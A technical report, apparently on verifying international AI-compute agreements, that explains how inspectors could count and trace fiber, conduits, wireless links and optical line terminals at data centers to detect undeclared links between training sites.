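START I, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, used a simpler method for checking what left a site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how monitors inspected outgoing vehicles at the gates, while a fence with sensors or cameras let them confirm that nothing left another way. Scher and Thiergart propose the same arrangement for data centers, mainly to stop people from moving chips in or out unnoticed, and think it could be ready in under two years. They say joint monitoring of network traffic may also be desirable but leave it aside. Gates and fences work for missiles and server racks because those are large, but a cable can run under a fence.

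An inspection that would reliably find a large cable could easily miss a small one that carries enough data to matter. A link in Epoch AI's 23-site design needs about 120 filled fiber pairs if the chips wait during each exchange. To conceal those 240 strands, a host would have to hide a large cable and the racks of line terminals that go with it. But one filled pair is enough for two sites to train a 5-trillion-parameter model synchronously. A coated strand is about a quarter of a millimeter thick, and a two-strand cable can be thinner than a pencil even with a protective jacket.

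A cable that thin doesn't need its own conduit and could share the large openings an AI data center has for power, cooling water, drainage and fire mains, so inspectors have to check all of them. Design rules help a little. The U.S. Department of Defense keeps telecommunications cables out of manholes that contain other electrical equipment, so a data cable in a power manhole at a site with similar rules would call for an explanation. There will often be an innocent one, because substations, pumps, cameras and fire alarms use fiber too. High-voltage lines also commonly carry fibers inside the wire that protects the lines from lightning, and utilities use these fibers to control the grid. A large AI campus is likely to have such lines running to its own substation, and inspectors who checked only the telecommunications entrance would miss the fibers in them.

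A link could also bypass the entrance rooms by going through a neighboring building. On Department of Veterans Affairs campuses, only the main building has entrance rooms, and cables run from its data center straight to a telecommunications room in each of the other buildings. At a campus with that layout, inspectors could check both entrance rooms perfectly and still miss such a link. Cables may also run through tunnels and crawl spaces, as CU Boulder allows.

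Inspectors could deal with this by drawing their boundary at either the wall of the data center or the edge of the campus. At the wall, they have only one building to search, but they have to account for every short cable to neighboring buildings, and there may be dozens. At the campus edge, they can ignore those cables, but they need access to every building and have a much longer perimeter to check for buried pipe. The campus boundary is probably better where one company owns everything and the agreement caps the campus as a whole. If the agreement caps each building separately, inspectors have to check the walls.

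### Radio, lasers and satellites

Some links don't run through a cable in the ground. Commercial microwave and millimeter-wave radios carry up to roughly 10 or 20 Gb/s over a few kilometers. Free-space optical links, which send a laser beam through open air, reach similar speeds but lose the signal in thick fog. An ordinary satellite dish carries a few hundred megabits per second, and large commercial ground stations reach perhaps 10 Gb/s. Laser links to satellites can be much faster, so these figures may soon be out of date.

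Two sites would need about 1,150 wireless links of 20 Gb/s each to exchange updates for a 5-trillion-parameter model at every step, so inspectors can probably rule out wireless for synchronous training on that scale. But with the 4-bit version of Decoupled DiLoCo, the same two sites would need about 100 Gb/s, or five links, and a 1-trillion-parameter model would need only one. The links' short range offers little protection, because a link only has to reach a nearby building with its own fiber connection, and from there the data can travel any distance.

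Inspectors should therefore go up to the roof. The equipment there needs a clear view of whatever it communicates with and a cable back into the building. The Department of Veterans Affairs gives rooftop antennas and satellite dishes a separate entrance room of 300 square feet, with its own conduits, so a visit that covered only the underground entrances would miss them. Aerial photographs can provide an independent count of dishes. They are less useful for an antenna behind a window or a plastic panel, and a narrow beam is hard to detect from the ground. Inspectors can be reasonably confident that a site has no large bank of wireless links, but much less confident that it has no wireless links at all.

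People can also carry data out on hard drives. An uncompressed update for a 5-trillion-parameter model is about 10 terabytes, which fits on one large drive. Driving from Wisconsin to Georgia takes at least ten hours, long enough for about 7,200 five-second training steps, whereas DiLoCo exchanges updates about every 500 steps. That is probably too slow to be useful, but between sites half an hour apart, the delay would be shorter than DiLoCo's interval. Inspectors would need to catch this at the gate, where their checks would have to cover objects much smaller than a server.

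### The example site's 12 conduits

Suppose six of the example site's 12 conduits lead to each of its two entrance rooms, and each group of six comes from its own manhole. The inspectors open both manholes and count 12 conduit ends there and 12 indoors, which matches the declaration. Four conduits hold one cable each, and each cable's jacket is marked as having 864 fibers. The running length marks on the jackets fit the distances on the drawings. The inspectors tag and photograph the four cables.

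The eight empty conduits take longer. The crew removes 16 plugs and pushes a rod through each pipe. Seven rods come out where they should, and the eighth stops 90 feet in. It may have hit a crushed section, a bad joint or a junction that isn't on the drawings. A camera sent in from each end may show the cause. If it doesn't, the host can dig at that point or accept that the inspectors will list the conduit as unresolved.

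If the eighth conduit turns out to be crushed, the inspectors can report that the two known entrances have 12 conduits, four with cables and eight empty. Before reporting that the building has only 12 ways in, they also need results from the wall survey, the checks of the power and water openings and the roof, and either the trench inspections or the radar and construction records that replace them. A careful report would give the two findings separately, because the first is close to certain and the second is a judgment that depends on how thoroughly the inspectors searched.

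The main concern with the empty conduits is that a new cable could lead somewhere new. It could follow a different route from the manhole and end in a room that the inspectors had no reason to visit, without disturbing any of the cables they had tagged. Pull strings are already in the pipes, so a crew could probably install the section between the manhole and the building in a day, undetected unless the plugs had seals that showed they had been opened. The extra capacity hardly matters, because the site already has 1,720 dark pairs, more than it would need for any training run described so far. With one 13,824-fiber cable in each, the seven usable conduits would hold 96,768 fibers, 28 times as many as the site has now.

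## Counting and tracing fibers in the meet-me room

The inspectors follow each of the example site's four cables indoors to the splices and patch panels where its fibers end, to confirm that the cable has the 864 fibers marked on it and to find out which are in use.

### From the cable end to the port

High-count cables usually hold their fibers in ribbons, flat strips of 12 fibers in 12 standard colors. An 864-fiber cable has 72 ribbons, so wherever the cable is open, an inspector can check the printed fiber count in a few minutes by counting ribbons. In the entrance room, a technician fans the ribbons out into trays and splices the fibers to indoor cable or to pigtails, short fibers with a factory-fitted connector at one end. Corning's *Outside Plant (OSP) to the Meet-Me-Room (MMR) Data Center Products* lists cassettes with the pigtails already in place and enclosures that hold up to 13,824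 splices.

The pigtail's connector plugs into the back of a patch panel port, and a removable cord plugs into the front. Inspectors should look at the front of a port to judge whether it is in use. The network company PacketFabric, for example, cables the backs of all its panels in advance, and data center technicians sometimes mistake unused ports for occupied ones as a result, according to PacketFabric's *Cross Connect Frequently Asked Questions*.

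One panel listed in October 2026 in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Data Center* section fits 2,304 fibers into 3.5 inches of rack height. Two of them could hold every fiber at the example site, so inspectors shouldn't expect a large room just because the cables are large.

### Making the strands add up

For each cable, the inspectors fill in one equation:

strands in the cable = strands terminated + strands spliced through + strands left unterminated

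A terminated strand ends at a port. A spliced-through strand continues into another cable without reaching a panel, and an unterminated strand ends in a tray with no connector. Suppose the example site's records give these figures:

| Cable | Strands | Terminated | Spliced through | Unterminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 864 | 576 | 0 | 288 |
| B | 864 | 576 | 0 | 288 |
| C | 864 | 288 | 144 | 432 |
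| D | 864 | 288 | 144 | 432 |
| Total | 3,456 | 1,728 | 288 | 1,440 |

The 144 spliced-through strands in cable C join the 144 in cable D. The host describes them as a spare route past the building. The two counts must match because each through splice uses one strand from each cable.

Next, the inspectors sort the terminated strands by what is plugged into their ports. At the example site, 16 are lit, 1,664 are dark with empty ports, and 48 are patched onward, meaning a cord connects them to another panel that leads elsewhere. The inspectors follow those 48 to a fiber room in a neighboring building, where they all end at empty ports. The site therefore has 16 lit strands and 3,440 dark ones, as the host declared.

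An empty port is much better evidence than a port with no light. A host could switch off a laser for the length of a visit, but an empty port can't carry data until someone plugs in a cord.

The unterminated strands deserve at least as much attention as the ports. If the inspectors find 1,438 cut ends in the trays instead of 1,440, they may have miscounted, or someone may have spliced a pair to an indoor cable that bypasses the panels. A host that expected inspectors to look at the panels would probably hide a link this way. However, large numbers of dark strands are normal indoors as well as in the street. Martin (2025), writing on a mailing list for network operators, says data center customers commonly install more strands to the meet-me room than they expect to need at first.

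### Why the records drift

In a colocation center, a cross-connect links two parties' ports, and ordering one creates written records. One party gives the other a letter of authorization to pass on to the data center. According to PacketFabric, the letter authorizes the connection and specifies the exact port and cable type. Equinix, a large operator of colocation centers, has the customer enter its own patch panel as the "A-side" of the order and takes the other end, the "Z-side", from the letter.

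Operators document disconnections much less reliably because nobody earns money from them. According to Telescent's *Don't solve only half the problem* (2021), the cheapest method is to stop billing the customer, mark the port as unused in the database and leave the cord in place. A more careful operator sends a technician to unplug the cord, but the technician rarely pulls it out of the tray because that could disturb live cords on top. The article adds that many colocation centers run quarterly audits and never find their inventory fully accurate.

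Telescent sells robotic patch panels and so has an interest in criticizing manual ones, but other companies describe similar problems. PacketFabric warns that a port may be occupied because nobody removed the previous cross-connect. Equinix promotes digital letters of authorization partly to reduce data errors and busy ports. The consultancy SCTG describes a circuit that took five months to get working after technicians couldn't find the panel or jack the carrier had specified.

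Inspectors can't easily tell a forgotten cord from a hidden link, because both are physical connections that don't appear in the records. An agreement could give the host a few months before the first inspection to remove dead cords and correct its database. After that, an unrecorded cord would be harder to excuse. Some panels detect when someone plugs in or removes a cord. CommScope's *Automated infrastructure management* describes an international standard that requires such systems to update their records automatically. The host still controls the database, so inspectors would have to compare it with the ports.

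### Four instruments

A visual fault locator is a small red laser that a technician shines into one end of a strand. The light comes out at the other end, or glows through the coating at a sharp bend or break. It works over a few kilometers, so it can show which port a strand in the entrance room leads to. The strand has to be out of service.

A clip-on live-fiber detector bends the fiber slightly so that a little light leaks out into a sensor. The Fiber Optic Association's *Fiber Identifier* describes models that can detect both ordinary traffic and test tones without disrupting service. AFL's *OFI-200D Optical Fiber Identifier* page describes one that also shows which way the light is traveling. Such a detector would confirm that 16 of the example site's strands are lit, but it can't measure how many channels they carry.

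A power meter measures the strength of the light coming out of a fiber, so someone has to unplug the fiber first. Two technicians, one with a light source at one end and one with a meter at the other, can confirm that both ends belong to the same strand and measure how much light it loses.

An optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR) needs access to only one end. It sends a pulse of laser light down the fiber and records what comes back, much as radar does. Glass scatters a little light backward along its whole length, and connectors and cut ends often reflect more. The result is a graph called a trace, with distance along the bottom, on which the fiber appears as a gentle downward slope with steps or spikes at the joints. The instrument calculates distance from the delay:

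d = ct ÷ 2n

Here c is the speed of light in a vacuum, t is the delay, and n is the refractive index, which is about 1.47 for this kind of glass, so light travels 1.47 times more slowly in it than in a vacuum. The 2 accounts for the light going out and back. If an echo arrives after 100 microseconds, light in a vacuum would have covered 30 kilometers. Dividing by 2.94 (2 × 1.47) gives 10.2 kilometers of fiber. The cable is slightly shorter, because it contains about 1% more fiber than its own length, according to the Fiber Optic Association's *Optical Time Domain Reflectometer (OTDR)*.

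| Instrument | What inspectors learn | Does it interrupt traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual fault locator | Which port a nearby strand leads to | Yes |
| Clip-on detector | Whether a strand is lit, and sometimes the direction | Normally no |
| Power meter | Strength of the light; with a source at the far end, whether both ends belong to one strand | Yes |
| OTDR | Length of the glass and position of its joints | Yes, unless the fiber has a filtered test connection |

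The filtered connection lets an OTDR test at a wavelength that the traffic doesn't use. Lightwave's *In-Service OTDR Monitoring and Mitigating the Effects of Raman Scattering* gives 1,625 and 1,650 nanometers as test wavelengths for a fiber with traffic at 1,550. Some of the traffic's light scatters into the test band, which can considerably reduce the OTDR's range. Operators can leave such equipment in place permanently, but for a single visit it may be simpler to take the eight lit pairs out of service one at a time. The other 3,440 strands carry no traffic, so testing them doesn't interrupt service.

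### What a trace leaves out

An OTDR measures the nearest stretch of fiber poorly because the outgoing pulse briefly overwhelms the receiver. Technicians therefore add a length of fiber, called a launch cable, between the instrument and the fiber under test. Longer pulses reach farther but show less detail. A 10-nanosecond pulse can separate joints about a meter apart, while a 10-microsecond pulse merges any that are within about a kilometer of each other. Inspectors would want a short pulse for the stretch near the building and a long one for the rest of the route. Even then, a good fusion splice may lose too little light to detect.

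Strong reflections can also produce "ghosts", which look like joints that aren't there. The Fiber Optic Association recalls a 40-meter cable that someone judged to be broken in the middle because a ghost at 80 meters looked like its end. The supposed break was the real end. An inspector who made this mistake could accuse a host of having an undeclared junction.

The biggest limitation is that an OTDR trace stops at the first amplifier. Long routes usually have an amplifier every 80 to 100 kilometers to boost the signal, and each contains a part that lets light through in only one direction, so no light returns from beyond it. On a route of about 650 miles (1,050 kilometers), like the one between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, an OTDR would cover no more than the first tenth. A more powerful instrument wouldn't help. EXFO, a test equipment maker, advertises a range of up to 250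 kilometers, but that is for coastal cables where the light can return.

Operators of undersea cables avoid this problem by sending the returning light back through the fiber that runs in the opposite direction (ISE Magazine, *How Magicians (I.E., Sharp Engineers) Create Magic Solutions*). This requires extra parts at every amplifier, so inspectors could use the method only on a route built for it.

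Inspectors should also take their own traces. A technician once sent the Fiber Optic Association (*Fake OTDR Traces?*, 2023) a set of suspicious trace files, and experts at the instrument maker VIAVI concluded that they came from a simulator because the noise was too regular, the distances were suspiciously round and the files were too large. A better forger would presumably avoid these mistakes. A genuine trace can also mislead if it comes from the wrong cable. In *Ghosts and Goblins*, Hayes describes a station where two cables left in opposite directions, one 8,000 feet long and the other 4,500. The crew called in an instructor for help, but they had been looking in the wrong direction because nobody had paid attention to the documentation.

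### Why a sample isn't enough

An inspector may have reason to test every strand, although commercial practice is more relaxed. Connectix's *Fibre (ISO/IEC) Field Test Specifications* (2017) has the owner of a new installation retest a random 5% of the links. The contractor has to test everything again only if more than 2% of those results disagree with the original ones. Sampling works for measuring the quality of a contractor's work, where a few bad links don't matter much, but an inspector may be looking for a single pair, which a 5% sample would probably miss.

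If N is the total number of strands, K the number of undeclared lit ones and n the number that inspectors check at random, the hypergeometric formula gives the chance of finding at least one:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the whole sample comes from the innocent strands. For one undeclared pair among 3,456 strands, K is 2, and a 10% sample is 346 strands:

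P = 1 − (3,110 ÷ 3,456) × (3,109 ÷ 3,455) ≈ 19%

| Undeclared strands | Chance that a 10% sample finds one | Strands to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one pair) | 19% | 2,683 (78%) |
| 18 (nine pairs) | 85% | about 530 (15%) |
| 240 (120 pairs) | Almost 100% | 42 (1.2%) |

The larger numbers are for one link in Epoch AI's 23-site design, with and without overlap between computing and sending. Sampling works very well for finding that kind of link but poorly for a single fiber pair, which could carry the updates for a 5-trillion-parameter model at every step. Under the commercial rule, inspectors would check 173 strands and have about a 10% chance of including at least one strand of the pair. Even if they found both, the result would be below the 2% limit.

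A 19% risk of exposure might still deter a cautious host, and the chance of exposure grows with repeated visits. If the pair stayed lit and the inspectors drew a new 10% sample each time, they would have a 95% chance of finding it after 15 visits. At one visit a year, that would take 15 years, which is far too slow.

### How long a full check takes

A full check takes less work than one might expect. The times in this table are assumptions for a team of two, with one person doing the check and the other keeping the record.

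| Task | Quantity | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and log each port | 1,728 ports | 10 seconds | 4.8 |
| Examine cut ends in the trays | 120 ribbons | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Examine through splices | 12 ribbon splices | 10 minutes | 2 |
| Follow cords by hand | 32 two-strand cords | 15 minutes | 8 |
| Run an OTDR on terminated dark strands | 1,712 strands | 1 minute | 28.5 |

The total is about 53 hours, or nearly seven working days. Moving the instrument between ports takes very little of that time. In *Automating Fiber Testing in the Last Mile*, Yakhyoev, Talari and Thakur report that a human helper takes 1 to 1.5 seconds to reach the next port and 8 to 24 seconds to reach a distant one. Cleaning connectors and waiting for the trace take longer. If each OTDR test took three minutes, the check would last about 14 days.

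Without the OTDR, the team needs only about 25 hours to find out which strands are connected to something, so there is little reason to sample at this step. Sampling makes more sense for the OTDR tests because strands in the same cable usually follow the same route. A few dozen traces would show whether the cable as a whole matches the drawings, but they could miss one pair that branches off at a splice case.

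A busy colocation center would take much longer, and inspectors might not be allowed to trace other customers' cords. After buying two data centers in Ireland, Equinix scheduled six months to record and tag their cabinets, cross-connects, patch panels and fiber frames, according to its *Physical audit of assets at DB1 and DB9 data centres* (2026). The company expected no disruption to service. Its *Physical Audit Service* page shows that it also sells cable tracing to its customers, so an inspectorate could hire people who already know how to do this work.

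### Where does the fiber lead?

Inspectors who find that a strand is lit still don't know who is at the other end. The port label is weak evidence, since anyone with a label printer can change it.

A carrier's circuit record is better because it comes from another company, which would have to make the same mistake or join in the deception. But it covers only the carrier's part of the route. Lumen, a large American carrier, issues the authorization for connections at other companies' facilities but doesn't order, maintain or bill for the cross-connects. At the far end, a customer can run a cord from the carrier's port to somewhere the carrier doesn't know about. The record may also be wrong about the carrier's own network. An engineer on the mailing list of NANOG (2024), an association of network operators, recalls noticing equipment in a building that showed a carrier had lied when it said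 a circuit was optical all the way to its own site. If the host owns the fiber, there may be no carrier record.

A distance measurement can disprove a label but not confirm it. Suppose a label names an internet exchange at the end of a 10-kilometer cable route. If the OTDR shows the fiber ending at 4 kilometers, it doesn't reach the exchange without further equipment. If it ends at 10.2 kilometers, it may lead to the exchange or to any other building within that distance. The host could also coil several kilometers of spare fiber behind the panel to produce the expected length. Coiling only makes a route look longer, so the measurement still gives an upper limit on how far away the fiber can end, though the data may continue beyond that point through an amplifier or another terminal.

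If both ends of a strand are supposed to be at declared sites, two teams can test it at the same time. One team connects a light source and switches it on and off in a random pattern, while the other watches a power meter at the port where the strand should end. If 20 random on-or-off periods all match, the odds of a coincidence are about one in a million. The host could still have equipment in an undeclared building that receives the light and sends it on. To rule this out on a route without amplifiers, one team can plug in 500 meters of extra fiber while the other runs an OTDR. The trace should grow by 500 meters, which happens only if the glass is continuous.

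With both results, the inspectors can be confident about where that strand leads. On an amplified route, they can do only the pattern test, using the line terminals at both ends and interrupting the traffic. A match would show that the signal reaches the other site, but not what it passes through on the way. If the pattern never arrives, they learn only that the strand doesn't lead to that port. To find out more, they would need access to the real far end or help from a carrier.

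### Panels that rearrange themselves

Two kinds of equipment let software change a connection without a person moving a cord or making a splice. A robotic patch panel moves fibers inside a cabinet, while an optical circuit switch usually uses tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another. *TopoOpt* (2022), a paper on networks for AI training, compares commercial models. The robotic panel has 1,008 two-fiber ports, costs about $100,000 and takes several minutes to reconfigure, while the mirror switch has 384 ports, costs about $200,000 and takes about 10 milliseconds.

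Google has used optical switches in its data centers for years. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google has built and deployed tens of thousands of its own design, each with 136 ports on either side, and names connections within a campus and between data centers as the next step. According to Cignal AI's *Optical Circuit Switching Market 2Q26* (2026), Google's networks of TPUs, its own AI chips, are still the only high-volume use, but the report also lists "virtual meet-me rooms" and links between campus buildings as applications. *An Overview of OCS Technology and Applications* (Haddad, 2026), a presentation for the manufacturer Lumentum, also shows switches on the links between data centers. Inspectors may therefore find few of these switches in meet-me rooms today, but an agreement written now should allow for them.

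Google's design also weakens two assumptions behind the strand count. Its fibers run straight to the switch without passing through a patch panel, so inspectors would have to count them at the switch. It also uses circulators, which let one strand carry both directions of a link. A hidden link could then need one strand instead of two, and inspectors who sampled 10% of the strands would find it only 10% of the time. This matters mostly for short links, such as those to a neighboring building, because longer links usually need amplifiers, and ordinary amplifiers pass light in only one direction.

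A host with a remotely controlled switch could disconnect an undeclared link when inspectors arrived at the gate and restore it after they left. A robotic panel that moved one connection at a time might need half an hour to disconnect eight fiber pairs, but a mirror switch could do it before the inspectors signed in. The cords would look the same in photographs taken before and after the change. The switch's log might record the change, but inspectors could rely on the log only if they had reason to trust it.

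Counting every connection the switch could make is safer than relying on its current settings. Haddad describes a Lumentum model that handles 300 two-fiber links. Suppose the example site put one between 300 of its outside pairs and line terminals with room for only eight pairs. Those terminals could light only eight pairs at once, so the switch wouldn't increase the site's capacity. But the host could choose any eight of the 300 and change them within milliseconds, so the inspectors would have to find out where all 300 lead.

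## Reading the capacity of the optical line terminals

Inspectors at the example site already know that eight fiber pairs are lit. To find out how much the pairs can carry, they trace each one inward from the patch panel to the line terminal that lights it.

The term "optical line terminal" can be confusing. In home broadband, it means the provider's end of a network in which many households share one fiber. Equipment catalogs list long-distance terminals under "line systems", "transponders" or "DWDM" (dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which puts many channels on one fiber). An agreement that used the term without defining it could cover the wrong equipment. A safer definition would be any equipment that puts light onto a fiber leaving the site.

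### From the router port to the street

Filer and Baca (2019), two Microsoft engineers, drew up a reference link for distances up to 80 kilometers. Several transmitters feed a multiplexer, which combines their channels, and a booster amplifier strengthens the light before it leaves the building. Only about 1/250 of the light may reach the far end, so a second amplifier boosts it there before a demultiplexer separates the channels.

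The transmitters determine the capacity, and they come in two forms. In the older design, a router port sends short-range light to a transponder, a unit in a separate shelf that retransmits the data on a precise wavelength suited to long distances. In the newer design, a hand-sized pluggable transceiver (a "plug") does the same job inside the router port. Both are "coherent", meaning they encode data in the phase of the light as well as its strength.

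Model numbers are the easiest evidence to collect, and the data sheet for each model gives its highest data rate and its wavelengths. Filled slots show how many channels the host can run now, and empty ones show how many it could add without a new shelf. The shelves may be small. Gazettabyte's *OIF adds a short-reach design to its 1600ZR/ ZR+ portfolio* describes a shelf from the equipment maker Ciena that holds eight 1.6 Tb/s transponders in two rack units (about 3.5 inches) of height. One such shelf could carry the example site's entire declared capacity of 12.8 Tb/s.

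Power draw is useful evidence only with the older design. Meta's *10x backbone* (2025), which describes the expansion of the network between its data centers, reports that the company's old transponders each drew up to 2 kilowatts to carry 4.8 to 6.4 Tb/s. Each plug adds only 10 to 15 watts to the router. If the example site filled all eight pairs, transponders like Meta's could draw 130 to 170 kilowatts, which should be obvious on the transport room's power meter. The 512 plugs needed to carry the same traffic would add only 5 to 8 kilowatts, at a site that would use about 270 megawatts if its chips drew as much as those in Epoch AI's design. The plugs would fit into about two and a half feet of rack height at 32 per rack unit, the limit given in *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (Xenos, 2026), a presentation for Ciena.

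Coherent plugs also measure chromatic dispersion, which could help inspectors find out where an amplified route leads. Wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds, so pulses spread out, and the receiver has to measure this spreading to correct it. *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024), a standard from the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry group, includes dispersion among the readings a plug can report. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Wideband AR-HCF Transmission Under Variable Network Traffic*, a modeling study by two Huawei engineers, put dispersion at 17 picoseconds per nanometer per kilometer of ordinary fiber. A reading of 17,850 picoseconds per nanometer would therefore mean about 1,050 kilometers of fiber, which would be hard to reconcile with a label naming an internet exchange across town.

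Unlike an OTDR trace, the reading covers the route beyond the first amplifier. It resets to zero wherever equipment receives and retransmits the data. A host could also lower it with fiber that reverses the spreading. The plug belongs to the host too, so inspectors would do better to bring their own.

### Plugs and transponders compared

OIF has published standards for three generations of plug, each twice as fast as the one before. The table compares them with Ciena's 1.6 Tb/s transponder. The channel counts and totals are for the C-band, the range of wavelengths that operators usually fill first.

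| Equipment | Rate per channel | Channel spacing | Channels | Total per pair | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400ZR plug | 400 Gb/s | 75 GHz | 64 | 25.6 Tb/s | 120 km |
| 800ZR plug | 800 Gb/s | 150 GHz | 32 | 25.6 Tb/s | 80–120 km |
| 1600ZR plug | 1,600 Gb/s | 300 GHz (planned) | 16 | 25.6 Tb/s | 120 km |
| Ciena transponder | 1,600 Gb/s | 200 GHz | 24 | 38.4 Tb/s | 470 km in a field trial |

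Faster pluggable transceivers have not raised the total capacity of a fiber pair, because each doubling of the data rate has also doubled the channel spacing. A capacity ceiling per fiber pair could therefore remain valid when the next generation of transceivers arrives, but the transponder exceeds that ceiling by 50%. The 300 GHz spacing figure comes from a presentation published by Optica (2024) before OIF finished the standard.

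800ZR plugs were due to reach volume deployment this year, according to *Optics In and Around the Data Center* (Gareau, 2026), another Ciena presentation. OIF issued the 1600ZR standard in September (Semiconductor Today, *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA, doubling capacity per wavelength*, 2026). Products weren't shipping yet that month, according to *New Capabilities and Solutions for DCI* (2026) by the analyst firm Cignal AI. The firm also reported that the vast majority of 800 Gb/s coherent plugs shipped so far go into links between AI training sites. Finding many of them in a building is therefore a reason to ask about training, but it isn't proof by itself.

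### From 1.6 to 51.2 terabits per second

Each of the example site's lit pairs carries two 800 Gb/s channels. The host could raise that capacity in several ways without changing the fiber.

| Equipment on one pair | Capacity | What inspectors would see |
|---|---|---|
| Two 800 Gb/s channels (declared) | 1.6 Tb/s | Two plugs |
| Two 1.6 Tb/s channels | 3.2 Tb/s | Two units with different model numbers |
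| 32 channels of 800 Gb/s, filling the C-band | 25.6 Tb/s | 30 more plugs |
| 64 channels of 800 Gb/s, filling the C- and L-bands | 51.2 Tb/s | 62 more plugs, and L-band amplifiers |
| 48 channels of 1.6 Tb/s on transponders, in both bands | 76.8 Tb/s | New transponder shelves |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. If the host replaced all 16 of its 800 Gb/s channels with 1.6 Tb/s ones, an inspector would still count 16 channels on eight pairs, but the site would have 25.6 Tb/s of capacity. That is enough for two sites to train a 5-trillion-parameter model synchronously, which takes about 23 Tb/s. The host wouldn't have to wait for 1600ZR plugs, because it could already buy 1.6 Tb/s transponders.

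The L-band is a range of wavelengths next to the C-band, and using it as well doubles the capacity of each strand. It needs its own amplifiers, including any along the route. According to Meta, routes longer than about 150 kilometers need intermediate amplifier sites. Inspectors could visit one of these sites to check for L-band amplifiers. This test is becoming less useful because, according to Cignal AI, the L-band is becoming standard in nearly all long-haul networks, so many hosts will have the amplifiers long before they need them.

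Some upgrades require no new equipment. Juniper requires a software license before its devices can use 800ZR plugs, so a host could install the plugs first and buy the license later. Juniper also supports a longer-range plug that an operator can set to 400, 600 or 800 Gb/s. If a host declared such plugs at 400 Gb/s, it could double their capacity by changing a setting at each end. Inspectors should count every plug at its highest rate, whatever its current setting or license.

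### Line terminals inside routers

An inspector who checked only the transport room might find a multiplexer and some amplifiers but none of the plugs, which could be in routers elsewhere in the building. Meta notes that plugs have made the division between its routing and optical equipment less clear. Cisco sells plugs that send 800 Gb/s directly from a router or switch port, one type up to 120 kilometers and another more than 1,000.

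If a site has 100,000 accelerators with one 800 Gb/s connection each, it needs more than 1,500 64-port switches just to connect them all. Inspecting every port would take weeks and expose much of the host's network design. Inspectors can avoid this by working inward from the outside fibers, since a long-distance plug is useless unless its light can leave the building. At the example site, the eight lit pairs lead to eight multiplexers with two cords each, and those cords lead to 16 plugs. The inspectors need access only to the routers that hold these plugs.

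Short links may have no multiplexer. Meta uses simpler plugs for distances of up to 3 and 10 kilometers, with a separate fiber pair for each channel. A 51.2 Tb/s link to a neighboring building would then need 64 pairs instead of one, so inspectors are more likely to notice it by counting fibers than by looking for line terminals.

Future equipment may make inspection simpler again. Xenos describes a "full spectrum transponder" that would light an entire fiber at once and sit outside the router. Inspectors would have fewer, larger units to find, but a host that needed only a few channels might have to install 51.2 Tb/s of capacity.

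### Counting channels from the light

Inspectors can check the equipment list against the light in the fiber with an optical spectrum analyzer, which measures the amount of light at each wavelength. Many line systems have a monitoring port that diverts a small share of the light, so inspectors can connect an analyzer without interrupting traffic. Each coherent channel appears as a flat-topped hump. The analyzer can't read the data because it averages the light over far longer than one symbol, the smallest unit of the signal. At 120 billion symbols per second, each symbol lasts about eight trillionths of a second.

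The width of a hump in gigahertz is close to the number of symbols per second in billions, which gives an estimate of the data rate:

data rate ≈ symbol rate × bits per symbol × 2 polarizations × share left after error correction

An 800 Gb/s plug sends about 120 billion symbols per second, with four bits per symbol in each of two polarizations (two orientations of the light wave), for a total of 960 Gb/s, of which about 800 Gb/s carries data. Gazettabyte gives the symbol rate of 1600ZR as about 235 billion per second, so its hump would be almost twice as wide, and an analyzer would reveal the swap in the second row of the table. But some equipment can send two bits per symbol instead of four to reach farther, which halves the data rate without changing the hump. The width therefore gives only an upper limit on the data rate, and only if the inspectors know the maximum number of bits per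 symbol the equipment can send.

Even an exact data rate would not show how busy a channel is. Under the OIF standard, an 800ZR plug always transmits eight 100 Gb/s streams, even if some carry no customer data, so a nearly idle channel looks the same as a full one.

Inspectors also have to check that they are measuring the right light. A host could add another channel after the monitoring port or use a wavelength outside the analyzer's range. The best place to measure is the last accessible point before the fiber leaves the building. The host can briefly switch off a known channel to confirm that the port belongs to that fiber pair. Some line systems have built-in channel monitors, and Converge Digest describes a model that supports up to 32 monitoring points. Built-in monitors could save time on later visits, but the host controls them.

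### Filler light

An analyzer may show light across the whole band on a fiber pair that carries only two channels. Operators often fill unused channels with amplifier noise, because adding or removing channels affects the others. Saber and Jiang modeled a 960-kilometer link with 96 channels and found that removing four-fifths of them changed the signal-to-noise ratio of a remaining channel by up to 1.52 decibels, or about 40%. The noise keeps the total light steady. It also keeps the amplifiers' power draw close to its full-load level even when there is little traffic, so inspectors can't use power draw to estimate traffic.

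A continuous block of noise is easy to recognize because it lacks the gaps found between real channels, but operators can also shape noise to resemble channels. *Employing Channel Probing to Derive End-of-Life Service Margins for Optical Spectrum Services* (2023) describes a laboratory test with 88 dummy channels of this kind, each 37.5 GHz wide.

A dishonest host could hide real channels among the dummies. Inspectors couldn't rule this out by asking the host to turn off the dummies, because it could turn off the hidden channels at the same time. They could instead tune a coherent receiver to each supposed dummy. The receiver would lock onto the regular timing of symbols in a real channel but not onto noise, and it could be built to report only whether it had locked. Inspectors could also trace every input to the multiplexer. If the only inputs are two plugs and one noise source, and nothing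 else joins the fiber farther along, the fiber can't carry more than two real channels.

Filler may become less common if operators adopt hollow-core fiber, which guides light mostly through air. In Saber and Jiang's model, removing the same channels at the same light level changed the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 0.002 decibels. Operators might still keep some filler to protect against sudden changes.

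### Limiting equipment, channels or traffic

An agreement could limit the equipment installed at a site, the channels that are lit or the traffic they carry. An equipment limit would cap the combined top rates of all the transmitters that can reach an outside fiber. At the example site, a cap of 12.8 Tb/s would allow sixteen 800 Gb/s plugs. Inspectors could check compliance in one visit, and the host could break the limit only by bringing in more equipment or connecting hidden equipment. But the host could exceed 23 Tb/s by adding just 13 plugs at each end, and 13 plugs fit in a small bag.

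This limit would inconvenience an honest host, which would want spare plugs for repairs and room to grow. Cignal AI reports waits of 12 to 18 months for some line-system components, so companies have good reason to buy early. The agreement could let the host keep spares in a locked store, provided it asks permission before using them to add capacity.

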